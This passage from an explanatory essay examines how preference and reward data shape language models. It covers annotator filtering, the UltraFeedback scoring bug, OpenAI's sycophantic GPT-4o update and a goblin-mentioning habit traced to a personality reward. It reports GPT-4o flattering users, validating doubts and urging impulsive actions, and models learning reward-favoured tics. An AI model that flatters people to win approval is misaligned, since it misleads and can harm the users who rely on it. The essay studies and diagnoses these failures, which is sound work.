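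The ratio does not distinguish mistakes from opinions, and filtering on it can even remove careful annotators. Suppose each theme contains equal numbers of mild and severe prompts. One annotator rates every mild prompt 20 and every severe one 80. Their ratings vary as much within a theme as overall, so their ratio is about 1. Another rates every prompt about child harm 80 and every prompt about privacy 20, regardless of severity, and gets a ratio of 0. The filter would remove the first annotator and keep the second. Someone who gives high ratings to every prompt on a worrying theme will look both consistent and strict, which might explain part of the 13-point gap.

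Some inconsistency is clearly error. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 17% of the ratings annotators gave to different wordings of the same request were more than 30 points apart. A filter based on such comparisons would target mistakes more directly.

The filter does not seem to single out a demographic group. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave somewhat lower harm ratings, but personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, such traits barely predicted inconsistency. But people of any background can hold permissive views, and a filter that mostly removes permissive annotators will make the labels stricter, which is a directional bias if the annotators are meant to represent the public.

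Evidence from other filters favours caution. *Balancing Quality and Variation* tested three common filtering methods on two datasets with known spammers. The methods often removed genuine annotators who disagreed with the rest. When they removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer, so a search for erratic annotators would miss them.

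A developer could settle the question by asking the permissive annotators to rate the same prompts again a few weeks later. If they give the same low ratings, the filter is removing a stable judgement, though perhaps one based on a different understanding of "harmful".

### What public datasets leave out

Outsiders can rarely run such checks, because public datasets seldom include the necessary records. In widely used preference datasets, annotators hardly ever judge the same response twice. *Balancing Quality and Variation* looked for datasets that still contained the spammers' answers and could use only two of the 22 it considered, partly because some teams had lost the records.

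Of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, only Community Alignment had enough labels per annotator to compare individuals. Its annotators as a group strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. The other datasets may contain similar minorities that outsiders cannot detect.

Without these records, an audit can show that responses with a given feature win more often, but usually not why. Annotators may have been responding to something else correlated with the feature, and several sets of principles may fit the same labels equally well. Arena's bias against refusals, for example, could come from the people who choose to vote there, the requests they bring, or the way the site selects votes for release. Snapshots would help distinguish these explanations, but published datasets usually contain only the final version.

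## Three investigations that traced a fault to a pipeline step

In 2023, the data annotation company Argilla used intermediate pipeline records to find corrupted scores in the UltraFeedback dataset. OpenAI has since published accounts of excessive flattery in GPT-4o and a tendency to mention goblins that began with GPT-5.1. It traced both faults to reward signals rather than individual annotators, though its evidence is much stronger for the goblin mentions.

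### UltraFeedback's false tens

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the *UltraFeedback* dataset from 63,967 prompts, each answered by four language models drawn from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then judged every answer twice. In one step, it read all four answers to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In the other, it read one answer at a time, wrote a critique and gave an overall score of up to 10.

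Most users of the dataset wanted pairs, so a popular version keeps only two of the four answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) says this version treats the answer with the highest overall score as the preferred one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. A team at the AI company Hugging Face used the overall scores to train its Zephyr chatbot.

Argilla found the fault by sorting the winning answers by score and reading those at the top. Many had a score of 10 beside a scathing critique. In one critique, GPT-4 complained that the model had provided no output. GPT-4 had produced the critique and the score in the same step, so the mismatch could not have come from two judges with different standards. The bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), concluded that scores of 1 or less had turned into 10s or other high scores.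 That placed the fault in how the pipeline produced or stored the scores, though the report did not explain what had changed them.

To count the affected answers, Argilla's developers ran the critiques through a sentiment classifier. About 1,800 winning answers had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique. Higher scores went with more positive critiques among winning answers that scored 5 or more (a correlation of 0.35), but with more negative critiques among those that scored 9 or more (−0.60). The classifier made mistakes, such as rating the complaint about the missing output 99% positive. Argilla eventually narrowed the fault to about 2,000 examples.

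The four separate ratings offered another way to find errors. An answer with an overall score of 10 but a 1 on all four ratings was almost certainly scored wrongly, and it can be found without a classifier.

The false tens were a directional bias, because they always favoured the worst answers. The rule for making pairs then increased their effect. The two thousand false tens affected less than 1% of the dataset's 255,864 answers, but an answer with a false 10 was nearly always chosen as the winner for its prompt, so about 3% of the pairs had the wrong winner. If the rule had picked two of the four answers at random and compared their scores, only half of the false tens would have entered the data, affecting about 1.6% of pairs.

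### Separating the bug from the new scoring rule

Argilla made new pairs without waiting for corrected scores. In each pair, the winner was the answer with the highest average of the four ratings. Argilla then trained a model called Notus on these pairs, otherwise following Zephyr's recipe. The new rule changed the winning answer for about half of the prompts.

The false tens can account for only about 3 of those 50 percentage points. The rest came from replacing one scoring rule with another. GPT-4 saw all four answers when it gave the ratings, but only one at a time when it gave the overall scores, and answers of similar quality could easily have changed order.

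Two other teams compared the same rules. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter language model directly on 60,908 pairs made under each rule. Cui and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of score, mixed with other public data.

| Measure | Overall score | Average of four ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr and Notus, AlpacaEval win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
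| Zephyr and Notus, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Zephyr and Notus, average of academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| Ivison and colleagues, average of six skills | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Cui and colleagues, reward model accuracy | 69.9% | 71.0% |

The average of the ratings did slightly better in four of the five rows, but none of these comparisons isolates the bug's effect. Argilla removed the false tens and changed the rule at the same time. Ivison and colleagues describe the data they used as manually cleaned, but don't specify whether the cleaning corrected the false tens. Cui and colleagues found most of their difference on a single test set, where accuracy was 65.2% with the ratings and 62.0% with the overall scores. They suggest that separate ratings are more precise, or that showing GPT-4 all four answers together kept its scoring consistent. The false tens could also explain the difference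 if the overall scores still contained them.

The bug alone may have had little effect on benchmarks. Reversing 3% of labels produces as many wrong labels as randomising 6%, and the reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* still performed well with 25% random labels. But the false tens were probably more harmful than random errors, because they reversed some of the clearest comparisons in the dataset.

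Comparing a version of the data that uses the original overall scores with one that uses corrected overall scores would measure the effect of the bug. Comparing the corrected version with one that uses average ratings would measure the effect of the rule. In an edit to Notus's documentation, dvilasuero reported that the Hugging Face team had run an extra experiment to validate the use of ratings, but still listed the choice between ratings and corrected scores as an open question.

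Correcting the false 10s would also leave most of the dataset's doubtful labels in place. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model agreed with only about 75% of UltraFeedback's preferences. Even if that copy of the data still contained all the false 10s, they could explain at most 3 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement. Removing the pairs the reward model disagreed with improved two language models on almost all benchmarks.

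### How four ratings become one verdict

A rule for combining ratings can bias labels in one direction even when every rating is correct. UltraFeedback's four ratings do not include safety, so a hypothetical example with invented ratings for a dangerous request can illustrate this.

| Answer | Instruction-following | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
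| Refuses | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.25 |

The answer that complies wins easily. If the developer adds a safety rating of 1 for complying and 5 for refusing, and weights all the ratings equally, complying still wins by 3.8 to 3.6. If safety counts double, refusing wins by about 3.8 to 3.3. The finished pair records only the winner, so it doesn't show that the weights decided the result.

In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* tested whether UltraFeedback's pairs favour helpfulness in this way. It rescored 500 random pairs with two general-purpose reward models and a third scorer trained to judge safety. The general models scored the dataset's chosen answer higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The safety scorer did so in only 45.2%, slightly below chance.

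This result is consistent with labels that favor helpfulness over safety, but the evidence is weak. 45.2% is only about two standard errors below 50%. Many of the prompts probably raise no safety question, and on those a safety score may reflect something unrelated, such as length. A clearer test would use only prompts for which one answer complies with a dangerous request and the other refuses. It would also apply different weights to the same ratings to show how many verdicts depend on the weights.

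### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI edited the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

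Comparing the old and new versions showed that the update was responsible, but the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The rubric edit and AI suggestions in the earlier example combined in a similar way.

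One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the weights, but suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the correction. With weights of 0.8 for the primary signal and 0.2 for the thumbs signal, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, so the model learns to flatter even though both signals' scores are the same.

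Thumbs data are also hard to audit with the methods used for annotators. A user typically judges one answer to their own prompt, so an error model has no overlapping labels for estimating that user's bias. The signal also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about the source of sycophancy, because the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem for several reasons. Its offline tests, which it runs before releasing a model to users, covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

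The user trial had a more basic weakness, which was that its measures were too similar to the new reward to provide an independent check. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used it. If people give flattering answers more thumbs-ups, training on those ratings makes the model flatter them more, and the model then scores better in the trial.

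Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollback fixed ChatGPT, but it reversed all the changes at once, so it didn't show which one had caused the sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it added the other changes to the explanation and said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account includes an ablation, an experiment that retrains the model with one component removed.

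Training a model with every change except the thumbs reward would show whether the sycophancy depended on that reward. Training a second model with the thumbs reward but none of the other changes would show whether the reward was enough to cause it. Without these results, the thumbs reward is a plausible cause, and the published evidence supports little more than OpenAI's description of it as "likely amplifying" the shift.

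OpenAI changed its release process. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials went well, and sometimes offer volunteers an early version to test. The new tests should detect another sycophantic update, but would not detect an attribute that nobody had thought to measure.

### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

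A rise in a word's frequency does not show that a model has a tic, because users may be asking about different things. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the word's frequency with a matched baseline. For instance, OpenAI later found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere.

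This narrowed the search but didn't identify the cause. Nerdy's instructions were to use playful language, which partly explained the goblins. Users who chose Nerdy might also have talked more about fantasy games. OpenAI also suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions, because goblins seemed to become more common with each release.

To test this, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers that models had produced during reinforcement learning. Codex compared how each reward signal had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with how it had scored other answers to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality consistently favoured the answers containing those words, scoring them higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

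Comparing answers to the same task matters because some tasks tend to produce both mentions of creatures and high scores. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a task about fantasy games, which all score 8, and 100 to a task about tax, which all score 5. Half of the fantasy answers and two of the tax answers mention goblins. Across all 200 answers, those that mention goblins average 7.9 and the rest average 6.0, even though mentioning goblins doesn't affect the reward. Within each task, answers with and without goblins score the same.

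The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not measure how strongly the reward favoured creatures. The smallest sample that gives this percentage is 16 positive datasets out of 21. If the reward were unbiased and the datasets independent, 16 or more of 21 would be positive only about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage would be less likely by chance with more datasets.

The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or a playful style, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Either preference would teach the model to mention goblins, but the remedies differ. OpenAI could distinguish them by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions, as researchers have done with bold text and lists.

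### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked the rate of mentions with and without those instructions during training. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the habit had spread to ordinary conversations.

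If, for example, goblin mentions rose from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.03% of the rest, both rates would have tripled, but Nerdy answers would still mention goblins 100 times as often. The habit could therefore spread widely while remaining concentrated in one personality. But a second cause that affected all answers could produce the same pattern, and OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward to rule this out.

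An experiment prompted by OpenAI's report shows that this kind of transfer can happen. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to include the word "goblin" in every answer. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and the researchers then tested the model under the others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some more distinctive training prompts it mostly appeared only under the prompt used in training.

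The researchers measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from its usual state. They also trained models in three other behaviours, including sycophancy. The further a prompt moved this activity, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

To test whether this relationship was causal, they first taught a model to respond to a playful prompt as it would with no system prompt, then trained it to mention goblins under the playful prompt. The model still mentioned goblins more often under that prompt than under the others, but the first step reduced the gap from 62 percentage points to 51. For sycophancy, the gap fell from 26 points to 6. Making a prompt less distinctive therefore caused habits learned under it to spread further.

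These results support OpenAI's explanation but do not confirm it. Zhao and colleagues gave their models finished examples that always contained goblins, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward that tended to favour goblins. The researchers also did not have Nerdy's reward or OpenAI's models.

### Why the next model inherited it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after releasing GPT-5.4, and goblins became less common in that model's answers. We would expect a large drop whatever had caused the habit, because replacing every Nerdy response with an ordinary one would have cut mentions by about 66%. The drop therefore confirms that goblins were concentrated in Nerdy responses, but it is little evidence of whether the reward caused them.

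GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI searched the examples used in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen answers, and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Developers often take such examples from earlier models' output, so a later model can learn a habit from them without being trained on the original reward.

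Reusing a model's answers as training data makes a habit more common only if the selected answers contain it more often than the model's ordinary output does. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention goblins. A random sample of those answers would have about the same rate, but a sample selected for high playfulness scores might have a rate of 4%. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes the word more common, the outputs enter the training data, and the model becomes more likely to produce it. OpenAI did not report how much of GPT-5.5's increase came from the reused examples.

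OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. Employees had noticed the habit of mentioning goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress it. The instruction hides the habit but does not change what the model has learned.

The filter's success depends on its word list. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, and a filter for goblins alone would have missed them. A filter for every creature would also delete good answers about folklore or wildlife. OpenAI could limit this loss by filtering creature words only where the prompt gave no reason to mention a creature.

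OpenAI did not say whether the Nerdy reward came from a model trained on preference pairs or from an AI judge following written instructions. If it came from a trained model, OpenAI could trace the preference for creatures back another step, to the pairs the model learned it from and the people or AI models that labelled those pairs. If it came from an AI judge, OpenAI could edit the instructions and rescore the same answers.
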